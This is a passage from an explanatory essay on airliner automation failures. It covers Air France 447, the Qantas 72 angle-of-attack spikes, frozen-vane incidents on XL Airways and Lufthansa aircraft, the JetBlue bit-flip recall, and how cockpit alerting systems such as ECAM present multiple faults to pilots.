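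A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, which BEA considered separately, came closer to disaster. At least two of the A330's probes iced up at 36,000 feet, and both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13° and the angle of attack reached 10°. But whenever the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. The pilot of Flight 447 had a similarly violent first reaction but, unlike the TAM crew, kept pulling back through a continuous stall warning.

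BEA included only the 13 cases for which it had adequate records, so they cannot show how often such an event leads to an accident. But they are strong evidence that something other than the written procedure had been keeping these flights safe.

### Why this crew did not recover

The simulation is the best evidence that the pilot's inputs were to blame. The controls followed his inputs, the other copilot told him to descend, and the warning repeated the word "stall". The pilots never mentioned the warning or carried out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed.

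BEA could explain the first pull more easily than the ones that followed. The autopilot's disconnection startled the pilot, who had been worrying about the weather ahead. Icing had also made his display show a loss of about 300 feet and a descent of 600 feet a minute, so he may have been trying to regain altitude. BEA could only suggest possible reasons why he kept pulling, including preoccupation with the roll and a wish to climb out of the cloud. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of excessive speed. After the long warning ended, he said he had the impression they were going fast, and he tried to extend the speed brakes.

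The cockpit alerts made these mistakes easier. The A330's electronic messages listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, but none identified the inconsistent airspeeds that caused them. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum. The chime for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The aural stall warning had no dedicated visual signal.

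The flight director may have done more harm. Its guidance bars disappeared when the computers lost valid airspeeds and came back when two sources agreed. They then guided the pilot to hold a set vertical speed, first a climb of 6,000 feet a minute and later one of 1,400. During the long stall warning, following the bars would have required a nose-up attitude of about 12.5°. BEA thought the bars had probably influenced the pilot, but investigators had to reconstruct their positions because the recorder did not store them.

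The pilots got few other clues from the controls. In alternate law, the aircraft trims itself, so the pilot does not have to pull harder as it slows. The tail trim moved from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. Each pilot has a separate sidestick, and neither can easily see how the other is moving theirs.

The third explanation is that the automation worked so well that pilots had almost no practice without it. The copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Both had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, but the simulated fault produced none of the messages they faced on Flight 447. They had practiced stalls at about 10,000 feet, and they were expecting the warning when it came. BEA also thought the flying pilot might not have understood that the aircraft no longer had the stall protection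 of normal law.

Comparison with other flights suggests that no single one of these factors explains the accident. Other crews had similar displays, often doubted the stall warning and also failed to use the procedure, so this crew's confusion was not exceptional. But those crews kept control, which shows that the displays did not make an accident inevitable. Lack of practice links the displays to this crew's loss of control, since a pilot used to flying by hand at 35,000 feet would have known how little movement the stick needed.

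The larger failure was that the industry had misinterpreted the earlier incidents. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew about probe icing and had concentrated on reducing it with better probes. They accepted the remaining risk because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path, but they had not noticed that crews were not using the procedure. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the type of probe fitted to Flight 447, and the airline modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. EASA, the European regulator, had reviewed the icing events and decided not to make the change compulsory.

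### The criminal case

French prosecutors charged both companies with involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted them. It found they had been imprudent in some respects but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 May 2026. It found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum for the offence (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on probe icing and inadequate training (Airways, *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*). Airbus said it planned to appeal (Al Jazeera, *French court finds Airbus,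 Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026), as did Air France (Statement, *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash*, 2026).

The words "solely and entirely" go further than BEA's findings, which include the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall in the sequence that led to the crash. However, the court was deciding legal responsibility, and BEA does not assign blame. The court's criticism of how the companies handled known risks closely resembles BEA's account of the earlier incidents.

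### Planning for the handover

An integrated design needs a plan for when it can no longer tell which data are right. On the A330, the plan was to disconnect the autopilot, remove the stall protection and rely on the pilots to diagnose the fault and remember the right procedure. BEA concluded that this safety model assumed pilots would first control the flight path and then quickly diagnose the fault. A crew too surprised to control the flight path would probably also fail to diagnose the fault.

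Several of BEA's 41 recommendations describe a better way to hand the problem back to the crew. The computers had detected the icing, so BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for it. With that warning, the pilots would not have had to infer a blocked probe from a list of disconnected systems.

BEA also wanted the information still available to pilots during the failure to be useful. It asked EASA to review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds and to consider requiring a visual signal alongside the sound. It asked both EASA and the FAA to consider an AoA indicator for pilots. BEA recommended that the flight director either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. It also recommended that EASA review whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on after a failure, as they already did with the autopilot.

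The instructions also have to suit the situation. The memorised pitch for unreliable airspeed in the cruise was 5°, about twice the 2.5° at which Flight 447 had been flying level. Some crews thought the procedure was unsuitable at high altitude, or unnecessary when the aircraft was already stable. A simpler instruction for the first few seconds, to keep the wings level and leave pitch and thrust near their cruise settings, would have matched what the surviving crews did.

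The BEA's training recommendations included regular practice at flying by hand near the stall, including at high altitude, and simulator exercises that surprise pilots. The backup speeds on the A350 and 787 make a complete handover less likely, so pilots have fewer chances to learn from one in service and must get more of their practice in the simulator.

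## How can a fault-tolerant system go wrong?

The computers on Air France Flight 447 detected the bad airspeeds. But on five other flights between 2005 and 2025, the system built to contain a fault missed it, or apparently did, and the aircraft kept relying on bad data. One of these flights crashed, killing all seven people on board. The other four landed safely, but sudden pitch-downs on two of them injured at least 141 people.

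### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of the A330's three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began sending brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian accident investigators' final report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), the unit sometimes labelled the value of one measurement as another, so the flight control computers could receive an unrelated number as an angle of attack (AoA). The unit marked its inertial data as invalid but kept marking its air data as valid.

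The A330's computers checked the AoA 25 times a second. For most measurements they used the median of three sources, but Airbus had made an exception for this one. Vane 1 is on the left of the nose, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. In a sideslip, both right-hand vanes could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

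- They limited how quickly the average could change.
- If vane 1 or vane 2 strayed too far from the median of all three, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If any vane stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could use an old value during a manoeuvre. After that, the computers had to take a new average of vanes 1 and 2. They did not compare that first sample with the median or limit its change from the previous value.

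Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation. The table follows its values, with time measured from the start of the first spike.

| Time (seconds) | AoA from unit 1 | AoA from unit 2 | AoA the computers used | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Normal average |
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Unit 1 is too far from the median, so the computers hold the old value |
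| Before 1.0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | The spike ends too soon for the computers to reject the unit |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | A second spike is present when the computers take the unchecked average |
| After about 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling from 26° | The second spike has ended, but the limit on changes slows the return |

The third safeguard never acted because each spike lasted less than a second. The first safeguard, a limit meant to soften false jumps, made matters worse by delaying the return to the true angle. A plain median would have stayed at 2.3° throughout.

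At 26°, the stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and a function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6° at the same time. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts undone. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured.

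The computers' command and monitoring channels detected a problem because their elevator calculations disagreed. They had sampled the AoA at slightly different moments, so the false value reached them at different times. The first computer stopped controlling the elevators, but the other primary computers used the same algorithm and the same faulty unit, and the aircraft pitched down again two minutes and 41 seconds later. The resulting faults put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the stall protection.

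The 1.2-second rule was a safety improvement. Airbus had started with the algorithm from the A320, but on a test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 briefly gave wrong readings and the computers rejected the correct reading from vane 1. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to deal with that. In its safety assessment, Airbus recognised that a false high angle could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was two units sending wrong data at once. The ADIRU maker had not listed repeated spikes from one unit in its failure analysis.

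The design was acceptable under the certification rules, which allowed a failure of this severity up to once in ten million flight hours. The ATSB found only this one case in over 28 million hours. Airbus's target had been once in a billion hours. A single event cannot establish a rate, but it shows that the calculation behind that target left out a cause. Airbus later rewrote the algorithm.

ATSB never found what set off the spikes. The same unit had produced them on the same aircraft in September 2006, and a different unit did so on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. Software bugs, hardware faults and electromagnetic interference all looked unlikely. ATSB also considered a strike by a high-energy particle but had too little evidence to decide.

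### When two frozen vanes agree

Airbus had revised the A330's algorithm partly to stop two wrong vanes from outvoting a correct one. On two flights by aircraft in the smaller A320 family, two frozen vanes outvoted a correct one.

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return an A320 to its owner. FlightGlobal reported that nobody protected the angle-of-attack sensors during a water rinse three days before the handover flight, and that water entered at least two of them. The aircraft took off from Perpignan, France, on 27 November. According to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet for the rest of the flight.

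About an hour after take-off, the crew slowed the aircraft to check that its stall protection worked. They were at about 3,000 feet, according to SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. The protection did not act at the expected speed, and they kept slowing until the aircraft stalled. They lost control, and it crashed into the sea. The pilots did not know that the vanes had frozen, and they had little training or experience in check flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

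On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao for Munich had the same fault with the opposite result, as its stall protection activated when the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigators, says the frozen vanes read 4.2° and 4.6°.

On these aircraft, the flight control computers compare each vane with the mean of all three. If both frozen vanes read $a$ and the working one reads $b$, the mean is

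$$m=\frac{2a+b}{3}$$

so each frozen vane differs from the mean by $|a-b|/3$ and the working vane by $2|a-b|/3$. The working vane is always twice as far out and reaches any rejection threshold first. As long as the computers have not rejected vane 1 or vane 2, they calculate with those two alone. The next table applies this to both flights. The Lufthansa readings for vanes 1 and 2 are real, but the other vane readings are illustrative.

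| | XL Airways, slowing down | Lufthansa, speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Vane 1 (frozen) | 4.0° | 4.2° |
| Vane 2 (frozen) | 4.4° | 4.6° |
| Vane 3 (correct) | 15.0° | 1.5° |
| Median | 4.4° | 4.2° |
| Mean | 7.8° | 3.4° |
| Vane 3's distance from the mean | 7.2° | 1.9° |
| Larger distance of a frozen vane | 3.8° | 1.2° |
| Average of vanes 1 and 2 | 4.2° | 4.4° |
| Effect | The protection stays off during a real stall | The protection lowers the nose without cause |

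Mid-value selection would have failed as well, since the median is a frozen reading in both columns.

A check against the lift equation could have exposed the fault. An aircraft that slows to two-thirds of its speed at the same weight, height and flap setting needs 2.25 times the lift coefficient to stay level. This requires a higher angle of attack, so if two angle-of-attack vanes do not move at all, they are almost certainly stuck.

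### How the Lufthansa crew regained control

The Lufthansa vanes froze about eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35°C, but this did no immediate harm. The A321's stall protection starts at an angle of attack that falls as the Mach number rises. By the time the aircraft was near 31,000 feet at Mach 0.675, this threshold had fallen to 4.2°, below the angle of about 4.5° that the computers were using.

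While the autopilot is on, the protection takes over only if the angle of attack is at least 1° above the threshold. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and disconnected the autopilot, and the protection acted at once. The computers lowered the nose to reduce the angle of attack, but the readings were frozen, so they kept commanding the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the nose still went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute.

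The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet. With the protection active, the stick sets a target AoA, which is the threshold angle when the stick is released and the maximum permitted angle when it is pulled fully back. That maximum was 5.8° at Mach 0.675, which was above the frozen reading, so the computers could raise the nose. But the maximum falls as Mach number rises. If it had fallen below the frozen reading, the computers would have commanded the nose down even with the stick fully back. Airbus later warned airlines that this could happen.

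At this stage the aircraft was level, but only while the captain held the stick more than halfway back. The crew confirmed that their airspeed was correct, searched the handbook and found no procedure that fitted. The rest took most of an hour:

1. At 08:11, the aircraft automatically sent its three AoA values to Lufthansa's technicians.
2. At 08:31, the crew told the technicians about the constant pull on the stick and a fault message naming AoA 3. The technicians suggested looking up the AoA values and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3.
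3. At 08:36, the crew switched off unit 3. Nothing changed, because the flight control computers had rejected it half an hour earlier. The crew switched it back on.
4. At 08:52, the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. They suggested switching off units 1 and 2 and, five minutes later, that unit 2 alone might be enough.
5. At 08:59, the crew switched off unit 2. The aircraft dropped to alternate law, the stall protection stopped and the captain no longer had to pull.

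The flight control computers had already rejected the correct vane and did not return to it when the crew switched off unit 2. That left them with only one air data unit, and the control laws withdraw stall protection in that case. The crew had found a way to stop the computers acting on data they could not check. Automatic trim and the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed in Munich 50 minutes later.

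The protection had acted on blocked vanes before. EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) describes an A330 on which all the AoA sensors became blocked in the climb, and the stall protection activated as the Mach number rose. The directive names the conic plates installed with the sensors as a suspected contributor. When the Lufthansa vanes froze, crews still had no procedure for this. A month later Airbus supplied one, which told them to switch off two of the three units, and EASA made it compulsory the next day. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) also ordered airlines to replace AoA sensors on the A320 family. BFU had examined the three sensors from the Lufthansa aircraft and found nothing to explain the blockage.

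### Malaysia Airlines 124: a failed sensor returns

On the Airbus flights, the system accepted bad sensor data from the start of the fault. Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 was a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. The aircraft's system had correctly identified and excluded a bad sensor four years before that flight.

The 777 has a single ADIRU with spares inside it, including six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset event* (2007), the failure developed as follows:

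1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers put out zero, but this one gave high values. The unit excluded it and recorded the fault.
2. Each time the aircraft's power went off and on, the unit restarted. Its start-up software did not check the stored record of failed parts.
3. On 1 August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculation.
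4. About a second later, false accelerations reached the flight computers, the autopilot and other systems.

As the 777 climbed through 38,000 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed message, and the indicator for sideways slip moved all the way to the right. The speed scale then showed the aircraft nearing its overspeed limit and its stall speed at the same time. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet and the airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, setting off the stick shaker.

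The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle responded by adding thrust, and he had to pull the levers back to idle by hand. The nose rose again and the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet. On the way down, he tried each of the two autopilots, but both times the aircraft banked right and pitched down. He flew back to Perth by hand. The crew had pressed the autothrottle's disconnect buttons but had not moved its arming switches to off, so it remained armed and added thrust again at 3,000 feet during the approach.

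Boeing's other types had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which listed simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings as one clue. The 777 had no such checklist, because its designers expected the integrated system to reject a bad source without the crew's help. The pilots therefore had less guidance than crews of older Boeings, for a conflict as confusing as any on those aircraft. The standby instruments and the attitude on the main displays were still correct, but the pilots could not tell which indications to trust.

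The ATSB concluded that an older safeguard had prevented a more severe upset. The flight computers compared some of the ADIRU's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and took a middle value. During development, Boeing's analysis had indicated that the false outputs this function was meant to catch could not occur, but Boeing kept it.

Fault tolerance had also allowed the aircraft to fly for four years with a failed part. The unit had logged a maintenance message, but the rules did not require an airline to replace the unit until a second failure produced a message in the cockpit, and then allowed three days to do so. According to Boeing, airlines decided on economic grounds whether to replace it sooner. The unit still met its performance requirements with one spare gone. The danger came from a sequence that no test had covered, in which a part failed and gave high readings,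 the unit restarted, and then another part failed.

Early versions of the software also contained the error, but other functions suppressed its effect. A 1998 update intended to make the unit easier to repair exposed it again. Four weeks after the flight, the FAA ordered 777 operators to go back to the version before that update. Boeing added an unreliable-airspeed checklist in December 2006.

### JetBlue 1230: a suspected bit flip

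Twenty years later, Airbus also had to withdraw a software update. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

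JetBlue identified the second of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) as the source and replaced it. According to BEA's notice, which is based on early information from the American investigators, the pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

Airbus came to suspect that radiation had corrupted data in the computer. A computer stores numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip one of them, which engineers call a single event upset. As an eight-bit number, 5 is 00000101. Flipping the second bit from the left makes it 01000101, which is 69. The particle does no lasting damage to the chip, and the error disappears when the computer next overwrites the number.

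*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences against such errors. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, though it does not protect the processor's own working storage. Redundant channels can outvote or disconnect one that has gone wrong. Software can keep three copies of every critical value. On the A380's landing gear system, which Daniels worked on, the software stored one of the three copies with all its bits reversed, and it restored a corrupted copy from the other two.

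According to *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes of the JetBlue event in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a radiation-induced upset. That conclusion depends on Airbus having thought of every possible cause. A similarly careful search did not find the cause of the spikes on the Qantas A330.

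### The recall of software standard L104

In an alert on 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable when running the L104 software standard. In the worst case, according to the alert as quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The urgency came from that risk rather than from the 100 feet the JetBlue aircraft lost. On the same day, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. The FAA issued a matching order.

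About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, around half of the A320-family fleet. Most needed only to go back to the previous standard, L103+, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed work, according to SIDC. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that Airbus had designed the withdrawn update to protect against loss of control in flight. Like the A330's 1.2-second rule, the update was meant to make the aircraft safer but had apparently created a new way for it to pitch down.

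The official findings are more limited than much of the public discussion suggests. The NTSB, which leads the investigation, released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026. In the text carried by NTSB Reports, an independent index of the agency's records, the NTSB cites Airbus's assessment that the design of the ELAC software was a "possible contributing factor". The text gives no cause and does not mention radiation. The agency had sent the ELACs to their maker, Thales, to be examined with its investigators present, and had sent other components to their manufacturers. German investigators joined later, with Northrop Grumman LITEF as their technical adviser. In May 2026, Daniels wrote that the investigation was still open and that Airbus had released nothing more.

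Daniels, an outside engineer, guesses that L104 added a function whose results the other channel did not check, and that its software lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data. This would explain how a single flipped bit could move the elevators despite the monitoring channel. He also reasons that an upset so soon after the update's release means that bit flips are fairly common and that most systems contain their effects. That is plausible, but one event is weak evidence for it.

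It is also unclear who wrote the faulty part. Thales told Reuters that the function depended on software it was not responsible for, according to a message by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin quoted in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025).

### Was it the Sun?

Airbus's public statement, as quoted by AirInsight, blamed "intense solar radiation", and its alert to airlines referred to solar flares. Solar physicists questioned this. Flares sometimes send out bursts of energetic protons, the usual solar cause of bit flips, but SIDC found that no such burst was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray more likely. A major solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level on 11 and 12 November, after the JetBlue flight and before the recall.

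The physicists have the stronger case. They agree that radiation flipped a bit but dispute that it came from the Sun, and the records for that day support them over Airbus's wording. The source of the radiation affects the size of the risk. If the software were vulnerable only during solar storms, airlines could in principle have avoided the danger by watching forecasts. But cosmic rays arrive all the time, so an aircraft running L104 would have been exposed on every flight.

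SIDC is less reliable on Qantas 72. To contrast the two events, it says the ATSB judged a particle strike extremely unlikely on the A330, but the ATSB in fact left the question open.

### What the pilots could do

| Flight | Effect of the pilots' controls | What restored normal flight |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 124 | They could lower the nose, but the autothrottle worked against them | Flying by hand |
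| Qantas 72 | None for 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and 2.8 in the second | The false angle faded and the controls responded again |
| XL Airways 888T | Controls available, with no automatic stall protection | Nothing |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Pulling well back held the aircraft level | Switching off an air data unit after 55 minutes |
| JetBlue 1230 | The event was over in four to five seconds | The autopilot |

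The pilots of the Qantas and JetBlue flights could not have prevented the injuries, however skilled they were. The Qantas captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond until the false angle had faded. People in the cabin were protected only if their seat belts were already fastened. The crew had received many messages in the two minutes before the first pitch-down, but none indicated a problem with the flight controls. The only message that identified the faulty unit concerned its inertial half. Afterwards, new messages kept pushing the old ones down the screen, and the pilots could not silence the false stall and overspeed warnings. They flew by the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 47 minutes after the second pitch-down.

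The XL Airways crew had the most control and used it worst, but they were relying on the function that had failed. As soon as the speed fell below the expected value without the protection activating, they could have taken that as the result of their test and recovered. They were at 3,000 feet, which left little height for a late recovery.

The Lufthansa crew had time and a remedy on the overhead panel, but their main displays didn't show the three vane readings that explained the problem. Technicians in Germany had those readings on their screens, but the pilots would have had to call them up through a maintenance menu. If the main displays had shown two vanes fixed at 4.2° and 4.6° and a third one moving, the crew might have found the fault much sooner. Billings had argued in 1991 that pilots should be able to check the data behind an automated decision.

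Airbus and Boeing have since given crews ways to take bad data or a faulty computer out of use. Airbus told A330 and A340 pilots what to do if an ADIRU produces data spikes again, and its procedure for frozen vanes has pilots switch off two data sources, which disables the stall protection. In 2006, Boeing added guidance to its training manual on disconnecting the 777's primary flight computers. These measures return part of the job of resolving faults to the pilots, who have to recognise that the system is wrong before they can use them.

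## Can the aircraft turn many alarms into one clear account?

After an aircraft rejects a bad sensor reading, the pilots still need to know what has gone wrong and what to do next. On the Lufthansa A321 in 2014, the fault message named vane 3, the only vane that was working. On Birgenair 301, messages about the rudder and trim appeared, but none about airspeed. Both aircraft had a central alerting system, which collects faults from across the aircraft and lists them in one place. These systems order messages and supply instructions well, but they can identify the cause of a failure only if a designer foresaw that failure.

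### Ranking and suppressing messages

Airbus calls its system ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitoring) and Boeing calls its system EICAS (engine indicating and crew alerting system). *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (ATSB, 2013), the Australian report on an A380 accident, describes ECAM on that aircraft. Warning computers continuously monitor the aircraft's systems. When a value goes outside its limits, a message appears on a central screen, with a colour and sound that depend on its urgency.

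| ECAM level | How the alert appears | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Red, with a warning sound | Respond immediately |
| 2 | Amber, with a different sound | Be aware of it, then take action |
| 1 | Amber, silent | Be aware of it |

If several faults occur together, ECAM displays the procedure for the most important one first. A more urgent fault interrupts whatever procedure is on the screen. If a message disappears while the crew are dealing with the fault, they may treat the fault as over and stop the procedure.

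The steps appear with the message, so nobody has to look them up. The pilot who isn't flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. Before using some critical switches, both pilots must agree that they have the right one. A second screen shows a diagram of the affected system. When the crew have dealt with every message, a status page lists the systems that no longer work, the limits that now apply and any steps to leave until the approach.

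ECAM also holds messages back at busy moments. It divides an A380 flight into 12 phases, from the first electrical power to five minutes after the last engine stops, and withholds many alerts during take-off and the initial climb. EICAS has similar rules. A pilot at high speed on the runway has a second or two to decide whether to stop, and a minor fault does not justify stopping.

Some messages report only the consequences of another fault. An engine drives a generator and a hydraulic pump, so when it stops, both stop too, though neither is broken. If the aircraft displayed a message for each, the crew would see three messages for one fault. After an engine shutdown, EICAS removes messages about the equipment that the engine drove. On the A320, ECAM draws a box around the title of a fault that has disabled other systems, and marks those systems with an asterisk.

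Both methods depend on rules designers wrote in advance, and a rule works only if the computers have identified the original fault. On Air France 447, ECAM listed the consequences of the inconsistent airspeeds but had no message for the inconsistency itself. Suppression can also hide a second fault. If the generator on a stopped engine is itself broken, the crew may not find out until they restart the engine.

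### The 737's lights and handbook

The 737, including the MAX, has neither system. When something fails, an amber master caution light comes on in front of each pilot, and a small panel beside it shows the general area, such as HYD for hydraulics. The crew look up at the overhead panel to find the specific light, identify the fault, and then find the checklist in a paper or tablet handbook. If an engine fails, lights for its generator and hydraulic pump come on as well, and the pilots have to recognise that the engine checklist comes first.

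Finding the right checklist page can be slow. On Lion Air 610, it took the first officer 72 seconds. A crew who misdiagnose the fault will also look up the wrong checklist. The Boeing 757 has a crew-alerting system, EICAS, but its crews still had to look up checklists by hand. Boeing addressed part of this problem on the 777, which displays the checklist for a message and ticks off steps when it detects that a switch has moved.

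A modern alerting system of the kind Congress waived for the last two MAX models would have spared the Lion Air crew some searching, but it might not have prevented the crash, because their checklist did not cover the trim. To prevent it, the system would have needed a message identifying the faulty vane, or one warning that the stabiliser was moving without a command, with the cutout switches among the first steps.

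### Qantas 32: more than 50 messages

Suppression rules are of limited use when damage has many separate effects. On 4 November 2010, Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after takeoff, a turbine disc burst in the A380's inner left engine. Some fragments passed through the left wing and its fuel tank, and others hit the belly. The debris damaged about 650 wires, according to the ATSB. Some of those in the belly were backups for wires in the wing, so the damage disabled backups as well as main systems.

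The first ECAM message reported an overheating turbine. Messages about hydraulics, electrics, fuel, brakes and flight controls followed, and the aircraft dropped to alternate law. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* cites reports of more than 50 warnings. The captain flew with the autopilot while the first officer worked through the procedures. Three other pilots in the cockpit were available to help. Two of them were there because the airline was training a captain to assess other crews. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to circle near the airport until they had dealt with the messages.

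About nine minutes after the first message, the crew began to doubt ECAM because it was showing problems in the yellow hydraulic system, which is powered by the two engines on the right, while all the damage seemed to be on the left. They checked the engine and hydraulic diagrams, discussed them and decided that ECAM was probably working. Airbus later confirmed that every message corresponded to a real condition.

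The crew were still right to check, because the aircraft's electrical monitoring recorded one switch as closed when it had physically opened. Airbus planned new software so that this error could no longer prevent part of the electrical supply from recovering.

The pilots also had information that ECAM lacked. The second officer went into the cabin, where a passenger, also a Qantas pilot, pointed to the tail-camera view on the entertainment system, which showed fuel leaking from the left wing. The crew had already begun transferring fuel as part of the engine failure procedure. When more fuel messages appeared, they decided not to transfer any more because they could not tell whether the fuel system was intact. The fuel diagram stayed on the screen for eight minutes while they tried to understand it.

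Some of the messages wasted the crew's time. Resetting the fuel computer brought back procedures they had already completed, and an advisory about low oil in the wrecked engine kept returning. They cleared the list 36 minutes after the first message. The ATSB says all the initial procedures took about 50 minutes.

They then spent almost half an hour calling up one system after another to find out what was damaged and what still worked. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, wrote in his book *QF32* that he stopped trying to track everything that had failed and asked what he had left, as if he were assembling a simple light aircraft from the working parts. To land, he needed enough fuel, thrust, control and braking, and it was easier to check those than to hold dozens of failures in mind.

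The crew had some trouble calculating a landing distance with so many failures, but found that the runway was long enough. They tested the controls each time they changed the flaps or landing gear, and touched down about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst. The A380 stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway. The crew could not shut down the outer left engine, which ran for three more hours until firefighters drowned it with foam. While it ran, ECAM could not reach its final flight phase and so continued to hold back messages.

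ECAM gave the crew instructions in a sensible order, and without it they would have had to find dozens of checklists by hand. But it listed the damage as a long series of separate faults, and the five pilots had to work out that a burst engine explained nearly all of them. They had time to do this because the autopilot still worked and the aircraft could stay in the air. The Lion Air 610 crew had 11 minutes in all, and the Air France crew had less than five.

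### Showing what the aircraft can still do

In *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, his doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Reitsma (2025) designed several displays that answer de Crespigny's question directly. He started from the idea that pilots mainly need to know how a failure limits where they can fly and land. For example, an aircraft cannot fly through certain clouds if its ice protection fails, or land on short runways if its brakes are damaged.

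Reitsma's displays translate failures and weather into limits of this kind. They include a map, a side view of the route, a chart of time and speed, and an overview of which functions still work. He tested them with 32 airline pilots in four scenarios. The pilots took a more active part in replanning the flight and made better-informed decisions, though not faster ones. With conventional displays, they often misread hazardous weather warnings, which give an area's coordinates, whereas the new map draws the area.

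The displays also coloured airports and airspace by suitability, and some pilots avoided an airport without understanding why it was marked unsuitable. That did no harm as long as the colours were right. If a bad reading had produced a wrong colour, the same pilots might have accepted it, with fewer conflicting signs to make them suspicious. Reitsma concluded that the information must be highly reliable and that pilots need training in how to check it, but warned that checking could use up the time saved elsewhere.

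He also estimated that the aircraft could carry out 39% of checklist items itself, and built an electronic checklist that did so when the pilot told it to. It did not automate anything involving the flight controls, and pilots could review the steps or do them by hand. In his experiment, it shortened checklists by about as much as he had predicted, and pilots' decisions were no worse than with the ordinary version. The decisions were not especially good with either version, because pilots sometimes made them without fully understanding a hazard or an operating rule.

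This is encouraging for automating routine work after a failure has been identified. It is little evidence that automation would help when sensors conflict, because flipping switches faster does not help a crew who have the wrong checklist.

### An assistant that starts by itself

Reitsma's pilots chose when to start the automatic steps. In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that starts without being asked, using a simulator at Cranfield University set up as an Airbus A330. Four pilots (two military, one commercial and test pilot, and one private) each flew alone, as if the other pilot had become incapacitated. During the cruise, the oil in one engine overheated and the assistant began the shutdown checklist.

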